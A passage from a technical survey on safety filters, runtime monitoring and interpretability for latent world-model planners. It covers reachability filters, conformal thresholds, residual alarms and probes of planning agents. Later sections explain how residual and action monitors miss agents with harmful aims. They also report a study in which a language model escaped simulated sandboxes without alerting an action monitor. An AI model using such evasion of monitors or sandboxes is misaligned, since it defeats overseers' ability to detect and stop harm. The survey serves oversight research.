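where $u_d$ is the desired action. The constraints are those of a constrained planner, but the only thing being minimised is the change to the first action. When the cart is at 6 metres and the planner proposes coasting, a switching filter lowers the speed by 2 metres per second. A predictive filter lowers it by only 0.5. The cart is then 2.5 metres away at 3.5 metres per second, and two seconds of full braking stop it exactly 1 metre from the wall. So small a correction leaves no room for error, so a real filter would also need the tightened limits that constrained planners use.

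These types overlap. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three methods that combine a backup policy with barrier functions or with prediction, and compares them by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged.

### Reachability inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, moved the safety Bellman equation into a latent space. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier trained on the encoded images serves as $\ell$. The world model's dynamics serve as $f$. The value function is a neural network that learns from imagined rollouts with a slightly modified equation,

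$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

The factor $\gamma$, just below 1, makes repeated updates converge to a single solution. When the robot runs, the filter predicts the latent state one step ahead and accepts the action if $V$ at that state is above a small positive threshold.

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. The latent filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a similar filter given the car's true position. Its safety policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs from difficult but escapable starting states, compared with 246 for the other filter's policy. When the researchers removed all right turns from the training data, the latent filter became too cautious, classifying states as inescapable if the car could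 escape only by turning right.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them, though it could touch and tilt them. In one run, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The failure classifier first responded at step 28, when they had already fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%.

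For a test with a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 deliberate spills. They then trained a controller on demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so that it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. Without the filter, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in 4, and in three of those only a single sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained controller, and it also worked when a person steered the arm. It worked on Skittles bags in new colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The encoder probably represented these as similar to the Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had never learned how they move.

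Nath and colleagues used a filter of this kind as a baseline for their constrained planner. It kept every run safe in the joint-limit task, but only 37% of runs in the rope task and none in the cube task. They were testing a rival method, so they may not have tuned the filter as well as its inventors would have. Still, a filter that works well in one latent space may not work in another.

These filters lack the main advantage of Simplex, which is that a simple, verified component checks a complex one. Their classifier, value function and world model are all neural networks. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance. They also note that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the world model's training data must include some failures.

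### When the model imagines an escape

When the training data lacks examples of failure, a filter can be too permissive as well as too cautious. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that must stay out of a rectangular zone. No recording showed the car entering the zone. When the researchers used the world model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car teleported to a safe place on the other side of the scene. A value function trained on such rollouts learns that driving into the zone is safe.

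The safety Bellman equation makes this problem worse because it takes the maximum over actions. If the model wrongly predicts that one action leads to safety, the maximum picks that action, just as a planner's search finds plans that the model overrates. The filter may also choose that action as its emergency backup.

To repair this, Seo and colleagues treat unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train five to ten small networks to predict the next latent state, and use their disagreement $u$ as a measure of what the model doesn't know. The margin becomes

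$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The filter then steers away from states that lead to unfamiliar territory, just as it does for known failures. The measure has to cover the state and action together, because the teleported car ends up in a perfectly familiar place and only the jump is strange.

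In a car task with few recordings near the danger, the repair reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 30% to 5%. The safety policy avoided the obstacle in 82% of runs from 181 starting states facing it, compared with 63% before the repair. In another simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 runs, failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the original filter and 20% with the repaired one. However, 8% of runs with the repaired filter ended without success or failure, up from 1%, and the filter overrode the controller in 38% of steps, up from 7%.

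The largest difference came with a real robot playing Jenga. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had previously toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the original filter and 8% with the repaired one.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on familiar recordings, since unfamiliar ones are by definition missing. The resulting statistical guarantee limits how often the filter flags something familiar as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses something unfamiliar.

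*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes such a miss. A simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. None of the networks had learned from data that included the zone, so they all made similar wrong predictions, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. In a more complex task with a robot arm, the same filter classified states as unfamiliar so often that the robot stalled. Cao and Bansal prefer to adjust the filter according to the model's observed prediction errors.

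Seo and colleagues add a last resort. If even the backup action has an uncertain outcome, the robot halts and asks for human help. Halting is sensible for a robot arm at a table, but some agents have no action that is always safe.

### Rules given as pictures

The filters described so far guard against failures defined before training, but an overseer may want to add a rule later, for example that nothing should end up on the left side of the table today. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user give the filter an image of the unwanted outcome. The encoder turns the image into a latent state $z_c$, which the value function takes as a second input, $V(z; z_c)$. During training, randomly chosen images from the recordings serve as the forbidden image, so the network learns to avoid the outcome shown in any of them on request.

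The margin now measures how different the current state is from the picture. The world model's own latent state was a poor basis for this. In the car task, a filter that compared unmodified latent states had a balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe states equally, of only 76%. Training a small network to make similarity reflect the car's position raised this to 94%, close to the 97% of a filter built for one fixed obstacle. Conformal prediction on labelled pairs of images then sets the maximum similarity the filter allows. Calibrating for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres kept the car, on average, at least 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres away, without any retraining.

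In another test, a real arm swept small objects across a table in 30 replayed runs, each with a different picture showing what was forbidden. The objects were in the forbidden region less than 2% of the time. Three filters, each trained for one fixed region, did worse, and none reacted when the forbidden region lay between two of the regions they were trained for.

This is one of the few controls on a latent planner that an overseer can use without interpreting the planner's latent states. The overseer specifies what to forbid with a picture, just as users of some planners already specify goals. But Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture resembles something in the training data, and they needed object positions as labels to train the similarity network. A picture also doesn't specify which of its features matter. Because the labels were positions, a user who wanted to forbid tilting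 an object would need a different similarity network.

### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

A filter that shares the planner's encoder misses whatever the encoder leaves out. Mootz and colleagues measured the effect of this in the ball-maze study, where the planner's encoder had dropped a plainly visible block. A filter that can't distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones can still be safe if it refuses actions in both, but it then blocks safe actions too.

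They measure the problem with a quantity called overlap. They group recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and similar actions, using 100 groups of latent states and nine of actions. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ dangerous ones, the overlap is the share of safe transitions that have a dangerous one in the same cell:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

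Suppose one cell holds 40 safe transitions and no dangerous ones, a second holds 30 safe and 1 dangerous, and a third holds 30 safe and 20 dangerous. Of the 100 safe transitions, 60 are in cells that also hold dangerous ones, so the overlap is 0.6. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both mixed cells to catch every recorded danger. It therefore refuses 30 safe transitions in the second cell because of a single dangerous one, as many as it refuses in the third cell because of 20. In total, it refuses at least 60% of the safe transitions.

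An action in this maze is five pushes on the ball, and the backup is braking. Mootz and colleagues count an action as hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows. They compared filters based on the three encoders from their test with pairs of scenes: the planner's own, a version trained with added safety labels, and the separate safety encoder. All three filters were used with the same planner and had a miss rate of about 2%. The table also shows two reference cases, the planner without a filter and the planner with a filter that reads the true state from the simulator.

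| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's encoder | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Same encoder with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| True state | – | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |

When the filter used a separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and far fewer runs ended in a contact. When the filter used the planner's own encoder, it nearly eliminated wall contacts, but mostly by stopping the ball, since 61% of runs ended without a goal or a contact. The separate encoder may have had more wall contacts because the ball kept moving and had more chances to hit something. Even with the true state, the filter left 22% of runs unfinished. A filter can reject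 a route through the block, but it can't make a planner that doesn't represent the block search for another route.

The overlap predicts the ranking of the filters but not their refusal rates, because each working filter uses a trained classifier that can separate safe from dangerous transitions within a cell. This is how a filter can refuse only 30% of safe actions even though its latent state has an overlap of 0.96. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. When the latent states are divided into 200 cells, it falls to about 0.85 for the planner's encoder and 0.37 for the separate one. An overseer can therefore use the overlap to compare encoders with the same number of cells, and can calculate it from labelled logs before building any filter.

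The share of safe actions refused also depends on the classifier. The same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it read the true state and 16% when it read the output of the separate safety encoder. The true state contained all the information, but the encoder had already arranged it in a form that made the decision easier. In the runs with the planner, the separate encoder used a classifier trained along with it, which refuses 19% of safe actions.

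The results come from one simulated maze and one world model. Each filter had 150 runs, and the goal was reachable in 109 of them. The difference in goals reached is too large to be chance, but a separate encoder may help less on other tasks.

### From one action to a whole run

The 2% miss rate comes from conformal prediction, applied here to dangerous actions. The classifier gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses scores at or above a threshold $\tau$. Mootz and colleagues had 598 calibration runs that contained at least one hazard, and took one hazard from each so that the cases would be independent. For a level of $\delta = 0.02$, the position of the threshold is

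$$k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor = \lfloor 0.02 \times 599 \rfloor = 11.$$

$\tau$ is the 11th smallest of the 598 scores, so the probability that a new hazard from the same source scores below $\tau$ and gets through is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

This limits the risk of a single action, but a run in the maze can last 60 actions. If each action has at most a 2% chance of taking the ball out of the recoverable set, the chance that this happens at least once in 60 actions is at most $60 \times 0.02 = 1.2$. A probability can never exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. If every action carried an independent 2% risk, about 70% of 60-action runs would fail.

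The true risk is lower, because the filter can miss a hazard only when the planner proposes one. In the recordings, 17% of random actions were hazards, and at that rate the risk summed over 60 actions would be about 0.2. With the separate encoder, 7% of runs ended in a contact. Neither figure is a guarantee, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and a planner may favour the hazards that the filter misses. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

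An engineer can get a bound for the whole run by making the level for each action stricter, as Nath and colleagues do when they divide their failure budget by the number of steps. The filter then refuses more safe actions:

| Level per action | Sum over 60 actions | Safe actions refused, planner's encoder | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 60% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
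| 0.5% | 30% | 55.5% | 24.7% |
| 0.2% | 12% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

A better encoder therefore matters more as the safety requirement gets stricter. To keep the total at 2% over 60 actions, each action would need a level of 1 in 3,000. Setting the threshold would then require at least 2,999 calibration hazards from separate runs, five times as many as the study had.

Treating each run as one case needs less data. The engineer records the lowest danger score of any hazard in each run and sets the threshold at the 11th smallest of these 598 scores. The filter would then miss a hazard in at most 2% of the runs that contain one, however many actions they last, as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs. But the filter changes the runs by refusing actions, so the engineer has to collect the calibration runs with a filter already in place and check the result again after changing the threshold.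 Even if the 2% limit holds, a robot that meets hazards in 1,000 runs a year could have a filter that misses one in an average of 20 of those runs.

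## Monitoring during operation: noticing that the model no longer fits

A filter's calibration holds only while new runs resemble the runs used to set its threshold. Over time, brakes wear, cameras get knocked out of place, and people give a robot heavier loads than it had in training. Overseers therefore have to keep checking the agent after deployment. They can do this without reading its plans, because a latent planner and its filter produce several useful numbers at every step:

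| Signal | When it is available | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | One step after the action | A worn part, a new load, a delayed camera |
| Ensemble disagreement | Before the action | A situation or action unlike the training data |
| Distance from the training data | Before the action | An unfamiliar scene, a dirty lens |
| Constraint margin or slack | Before the action | Plans that run closer to a limit |
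| No permissible plan found | Before the action | Cramped surroundings, or a larger model error than the engineers assumed |
| Filter interventions | Before the action | Worse proposals from the planner, or a filter that misjudges good ones |

Each signal is hard to interpret without a record of normal operation. Suppose a filter normally replaces 10% of a robot's actions. In 1,000 independent actions, the overseer should expect about 100 replacements, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A count of 150 would be very unlikely by chance. However, real interventions come in clusters, so the normal spread is wider.

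### Turning residuals into an alarm

The residual is the most direct signal because it measures how far a prediction was from what happened. Engineers turn it into an alarm in three steps.

1. *Normalise it.* Let $r$ be the residual, a list of $n$ numbers, and let $\Sigma$ be its covariance matrix, which describes how much these numbers vary in normal operation and how they vary together. The normalised size of the residual is
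$$d^2 = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r.$$
With a single number, this is the residual divided by its standard deviation, then squared.
2. *Apply a chi-squared test.* If normal residuals follow a bell curve centred on zero, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. In normal operation, it exceeds 10.8 in 0.1% of checks if $n = 1$, and 13.8 if $n = 2$.
3. *Add up small deviations.* A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total, so that many small errors in the same direction can trigger the alarm even if no single one is large.

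The cart's encoder mixes distance and speed, but this doesn't affect $d^2$ because any reversible linear mixing changes $r$ and $\Sigma$ in ways that cancel out. The overseer therefore doesn't have to know what the latent numbers mean.

Suppose the monitor checks the cart ten times a second. Full braking should lower its speed by 0.2 metres per second between checks, and the speed residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the brakes lose a tenth of their power, the speed falls by only 0.18 and the average residual becomes 0.02, which is one standard deviation. The cart then needs about 44 centimetres more to stop from 4 metres per second.

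With the chi-squared test at 0.1%, the alarm sounds when a residual is more than 3.29 standard deviations from zero. With the weakened brakes, this happens in 1.1% of checks, so the average delay is 91 checks, or about 9 seconds of braking. At 10 checks a second, the test also produces 10 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour, and operators would soon ignore them.

For the cumulative-sum chart, let $u_k$ be the residual at check $k$ divided by its standard deviation. The chart computes

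$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + u_k - 0.5)$$

and raises the alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The 0.5 is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect. With sound brakes, each check lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. With weak brakes, each check raises it by 0.5 on average. For example, residuals of 1.4, 0.2, 1.9 and 0.6 give sums of 0.9, 0.6, 2.0 and 2.1, although none of these residuals would trigger the chi-squared test.

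| Test | False alarms while braking | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, 0.1% | 36 an hour | 9.1 seconds |
| Cumulative sum, $h = 5$ | 38 an hour | 1.0 second |
| Cumulative sum, $h = 9$ | 1 in 1.4 hours | 1.8 seconds |
| Cumulative sum, $h = 12$ | 1 in 29 hours | 2.4 seconds |

The figures for the cumulative sum come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed residuals. Raising $h$ from 5 to 12 nearly eliminates false alarms and delays detection by only 1.4 seconds. A chi-squared test with about as few false alarms would take more than half an hour of braking to detect the fault.

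Weak brakes produce no residual while the cart is coasting, so all these times include only time spent braking. A stop from 4 metres per second lasts a little over 2 seconds, so with $h = 12$ the alarm would often not sound until the second stop, and then only if the monitor carries its sum over from the first.

These tests are harder to use on a large latent state. If $d^2$ combines 512 numbers, as it would for the version of TD-MPC2 described earlier, its normal average is 512 and its standard deviation is 32. A fault that shifts one of those numbers by three standard deviations adds only 9 to $d^2$, which is easy to miss. An engineer who expects a particular fault can detect it more easily by staging it first. For example, a few test drives with deliberately weakened brakes would show which way the residual moves, and the chart could then add up movement in that direction alone. Successive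 residuals are also often correlated, which makes false alarms more frequent than the table suggests, so setting $h$ by replaying recordings of normal operation is safer than relying on the table.

### How process plants check a controller in service

The performance of industrial predictive controllers often declines enough that they need maintenance within a year or two of being switched on. *Development of an integrated monitoring system for model predictive control* (Lee) attributes the decline to disturbances, changes in the process, model errors and sensor problems. The controller can also cause it, because engineers usually fit the model around the plant's current operating point, and the controller then moves the plant to a more profitable one, where the model fits less well (Pannocchia, Bottai and De Luca, 2013, *Application of a Method to Diagnose the Source of Performance Degradation*).

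Costs may rise because conditions have become harder, rather than because the model is at fault. *Multivariable MPC system performance assessment, monitoring, and diagnosis* (Schäfer and Cinar, 2004) uses two ratios. One compares past performance with current performance to detect a decline, and the other compares the performance expected from the controller's design with current performance to diagnose it. Suppose a plant's running cost rises from 100 to 125 an hour. If the controller's model also predicts about 125 under today's conditions, the conditions explain the increase. If it predicts 100, something is wrong with the model or the plant.

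To find the cause, Pannocchia and colleagues first test whether the residuals are white, as engineers do before deployment. If not, they test whether the controller's actions help to predict the residuals. If the actions don't help, the model of the plant is right but the controller is estimating outside disturbances incorrectly, and engineers only have to recalculate how it estimates them. If the actions do help, the model is wrong, and engineers have to collect new data and refit it. For example, a cart on an unexpected slope has the same residual whether it brakes or coasts, while a cart with weak brakes has a residual only when it brakes.

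This test can't always distinguish a worn machine from a faulty sensor. A speedometer that reads 10% low would also show the speed falling by 0.18 instead of 0.2. Measuring the distance travelled separately would show which is at fault, because the distance would match the speedometer readings if the brakes were weak, but not if the speedometer were wrong.

Pannocchia and colleagues tested their method on a detailed simulation of a crude-oil distillation unit, where the controller adjusts 14 settings to control 25 quantities. The method correctly indicated that a new model was needed. Recalculating the disturbance estimates alone reduced the controller's cost by 36%, and refitting the model as well reduced it by about 80%. The residuals still failed the whiteness test by a wide margin because the controller's linear model can't fully match a nonlinear plant, so an alarm based on whiteness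 alone would never have stopped.

An engineer can avoid this by checking whether the controller still performs as it did when people were satisfied with it. In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) apply this check to a simulated district heating network whose controller predicts with a neural network. They record 35 days of acceptable operation and summarise each 12-hour window with eight numbers, the mean and variance of efficiency, cost, limit violations and heat demand. They include demand because a cost that is normal on a cold day may be suspicious on a mild one. The monitor then calculates $d^2$ for each new window and compares it with a threshold of 15.51, the 95% point for eight degrees of freedom.

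### After the alarm

About one normal window in 20 exceeds a 95% threshold, so Mallick and colleagues wait for three days of persistent violation before changing anything. Their system then adjusts the controller's cost function and safety margins. It refits the prediction model only if that fails, since refitting can require experiments that disturb the plant.

Adjusting the controller was enough to correct two of the three faults tested. In one, the water supplied was a degree cooler than the controller had set, and in the other, demand moved slightly outside the range of the training data. Performance was consistently acceptable again after day eight in both cases. In the third, demand moved much further outside the range, and only a new model restored acceptable performance.

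A robot near people can't wait three days. It has to respond immediately, for example by driving more slowly, keeping larger margins or handing control to the backup policy, while someone finds the cause. If the model is the cause, the developer has to retrain it, repeat the tests from before deployment and recalibrate the filter.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* reports that plants commonly switch off poorly maintained predictive controllers, or narrow their permitted ranges until the controllers bring little benefit. Either response may be safe, but the plant is then paying for a controller it hardly uses. An overseer can look for the same signs with a latent planner, such as operators driving a robot mostly by hand.

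### Filters that adjust themselves

Some recent methods connect the monitor directly to the safety filter, so that the filter becomes more cautious as soon as predictions get worse. They use adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction for data that arrive in sequence and may change over time. At each step, the method sets a bound $q_t$ that a share $1 - \alpha_t$ of past errors would have met. It then checks whether the new error exceeds the bound, and updates

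$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which loosens the bound, and each success raises it by 0.01, which tightens it. The two balance when one step in five is a miss.

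*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this to a latent safety filter. Before each action, the filter estimates how safe the action is. After seeing the next image, it revises the estimate, and the error is how much the original estimate overstated the action's safety. The filter then passes the planner's next action only if its estimated safety exceeds the usual threshold by about $q_t$.

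The researchers tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. In some conditions, they added random errors to its speed or steering that were absent from training. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the safety estimate was below its threshold:

| Condition | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
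|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Steering errors | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Speed errors | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always reached its goals. In a harder driving task with movable obstacles, the car took 140 unsafe steps per 1,000 with a fixed threshold and 20 with an adaptive threshold set to a target miss rate of 0.1. But both filters sharply reduced the number of goals it reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one.

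These tables count low safety estimates, not collisions, and the estimates come from the same learned function that the filter relies on. In Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone test, for example, the car moved faster than its world model predicted, but the original and revised safety estimates both came from that model and agreed. The adaptive filter's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, so its threshold didn't adjust, and the car crashed.

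Cao and Bansal therefore use the size of the residual itself, making the bound $q_t$ the radius of a ball around the next predicted state. The filter finds the state in this ball with the lowest safety value and acts as if the agent were about to enter it. For example, if recent predictions of a cart's position had been off by up to half a metre, the filter would treat the cart as half a metre closer to the wall. An upper limit on the radius keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to anything physical. In the slippery zone, the residual rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

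They also ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, some of which would have missed the bin, and counted how many of these each filter rescued. When they made the arm jerk the tomato out suddenly, their filter and the ensemble-based filter by Seo and colleagues both rescued many of the throws. The fixed-threshold filter and the one by Huriot and colleagues mostly failed.

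When the camera images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the other filters. The ensemble missed the error, as it had in the slippery zone, probably because the old images looked familiar. Detecting unfamiliar situations and measuring residuals therefore catch different faults, so an overseer has reason to use both. Ensemble disagreement can give a warning before the agent acts, but a residual appears only after a prediction has failed, so Cao and Bansal's filter reacts too late if the first bad prediction leads straight to a crash.

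### Why a long-run average is a weak guarantee

Adaptive conformal inference has an unusually general guarantee. After $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{\lambda T},$$

however the errors behave, if $\alpha_t$ starts at the target $\alpha$. With the settings above, this is $17/T$, so at most 37% of the first 100 steps can be misses, and at most 21.7% of the first 1,000.

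Limiting the chance of a miss at every step, including the dangerous ones, would give a stronger guarantee than limiting the average, which allows misses to cluster. If a cart spends 800 of 1,000 steps coasting in the open and 200 approaching the wall, the filter could be right on all 800 and wrong on all 200 and still meet its 20% target. A useless rule could also meet the target by setting an infinite bound on four steps out of five and a bound of zero on the fifth.

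The update rule limits how long a run of misses can last. Starting from $\alpha_t = 0.2$, five misses in a row bring $\alpha_t$ to zero, which makes the bound infinite and switches the filter of Huriot and colleagues to its backup. At ten steps a second this takes half a second, during which a cart moving at 4 metres per second travels 2 metres. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their guarantee soft. They also assume only that the backup is the safest policy available, not that it is safe.

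Cao and Bansal's guarantee is even weaker, because the limit on the radius can cause further misses. With the settings they used on the real arm, it guarantees only that there is at least a 75% chance that no more than 62 of the first 100 residuals exceed the radius. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. The experiments support the method much better than the theorem does.

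### Accurate predictions and bad aims

All the residual tests detect prediction errors, not intentions. When a penalty on braking led the cart's planner to prefer plan C, its model predicted the motion correctly all the way to the wall, so the residuals would have been practically zero until impact. A residual monitor is unlikely to flag an agent with a harmful aim and an accurate model, and improving the model makes the residuals even smaller. Unintended failures can also leave no residual, as with the encoder's hidden variables.

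Constraint margins and filter interventions reveal somewhat more about the planner's aims. If a robot's model is accurate but its planner keeps proposing actions that the filter blocks, the cost function is a likely cause. But neither signal would detect a planner pursuing a harmful outcome that nobody had thought to forbid.

### Watching what the agent does

An overseer can also monitor the agent's actions instead of its internals. For a robot, this could mean a light curtain that stops the arm when a person reaches in, or a separate sensor that measures speed and force. Such checks work with any architecture, and errors in the agent's encoder or world model don't affect them. Taylor and colleagues say that action monitoring provides basic protection where harmful actions are easy to recognize, but is not enough by itself.

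The monitor is weakest when harmful and harmless plans start in the same way, as the cart's plans B and C do. To flag plan C in time, it would have to predict where the actions lead, and it would then be a safety filter that relies on a model that can be wrong. Some harm also comes from steps that each look ordinary, as when a robot gradually stacks boxes in front of a fire exit.

Evidence from language models suggests that this floor may be getting lower. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to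 try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, perhaps because there was more to detect.

OpenAI's researchers report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that, in practical settings, monitors that read a model's chain of thought outperform those that see only its actions. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether action monitoring, combined with safeguards such as blocking or rolling back suspicious actions, would be enough to prevent harm. Rolling back is an option mainly for software. A robot that has spilled rice can't undo the spill, so its overseer depends more on warnings before the robot acts.

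## Translating latent plans into a form people can read

A warning before the agent acts is more useful if it includes what the agent is about to do. Researchers have tried four ways of turning the numbers inside a network into something people can read. They have decoded predicted states into pictures or physical quantities, trained probes to read off planned actions, traced the circuit that builds the plan, and translated internal activity into sentences. Each method can produce a convincing plan that the agent doesn't follow, so an overseer has to test whether the translation matches what drives the agent's behaviour.

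### Decoding predicted states

An explicit latent planner produces a list of actions and a rollout of predicted states, so only the states need translating. An engineer freezes the encoder, runs it on recorded observations, and trains a decoder to recover the original pictures, or quantities such as position and speed, from the latent states. The engineer then runs the decoder on the rollout's predicted states.

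The cart's encoder is simple enough to invert by hand. The distance from the wall is $5(x+y)$ and the speed is $5(x-y)$. Plan C's predicted states, (1.0, 0.2), (0.6, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.2), therefore decode to distances of 6, 2 and 0 metres and speeds of 4, 4 and 2 metres per second. A reader can now see that the cart is predicted to hit the wall, which was not visible in the log.

When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded latent states in this way, the errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for speeds, as a percentage of the errors of a control trained on shuffled targets. A still image doesn't show speed, so a few decoded quantities may be more useful than an image for a moving robot.

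A decoded rollout shows what the model predicts, so even with a good decoder, the overseer still has to check whether the prediction is right. In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a cart-pole planner the true simulator as its dynamics model, then added more and more noise to the predictions. The planner's reward fell, even though the decoders still recovered the physical state perfectly from the latent states.

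Image decoders are also limited because they learn from pictures of real situations. The cart's faulty model, for example, can predict a cart 2 metres beyond the wall, but a decoder trained only on pictures of carts in front of walls may draw this one in front of the wall too. Similarly, if the encoder has dropped a movable block, the decoder lacks the information to place it correctly. The overseer can catch some of these errors by encoding the decoded picture again and comparing the result with the predicted state. This comparison is the first of Hansen and Wang's warning signals.

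### Reading planned moves with probes

An implicit planner has no rollout to decode, so researchers first have to find out whether it represents a plan. Several have looked for plans in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error, without a world model. The agent has three layers, each of which runs three times per move and stores 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board. For each square, the researchers asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never, and the researchers could determine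 the correct one after watching the whole game.

The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe for one square reads that square's 32 numbers and has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, the researchers measured macro F1, which gives all five answers equal weight. If "never" were right for 90% of squares, a probe that always gave this answer would be 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of about 0.19. By this measure, the probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan became more accurate as the network kept computing.

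To test whether the agent used this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short one. The researchers then edited its internal state, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the share of 200 levels that the agent then solved by the long route, next to the result of adding patterns from untrained probes:

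| Layer edited | Agent's route | Untrained probe | Box's route | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot between probes. The 56% for box routes in the first layer is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the third-layer results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode.

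### Tracing the circuit that forms a plan

A probe can find a plan without revealing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected, one by one, the 96 channels of another Sokoban agent of the same design. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across the whole board. In 59 of the channels, which they call path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Anyone who knows which direction each channel represents can read the plan without a probe.

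The researchers also worked out from the network's weights how the plan forms.

1. Weights connected to the input switch on path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other weights extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
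4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues then tested their labels. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the agent's solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. In a second test on 10,000 moves, they edited the box and agent channels to make the agent choose a different move, and succeeded in 88.1% of cases.

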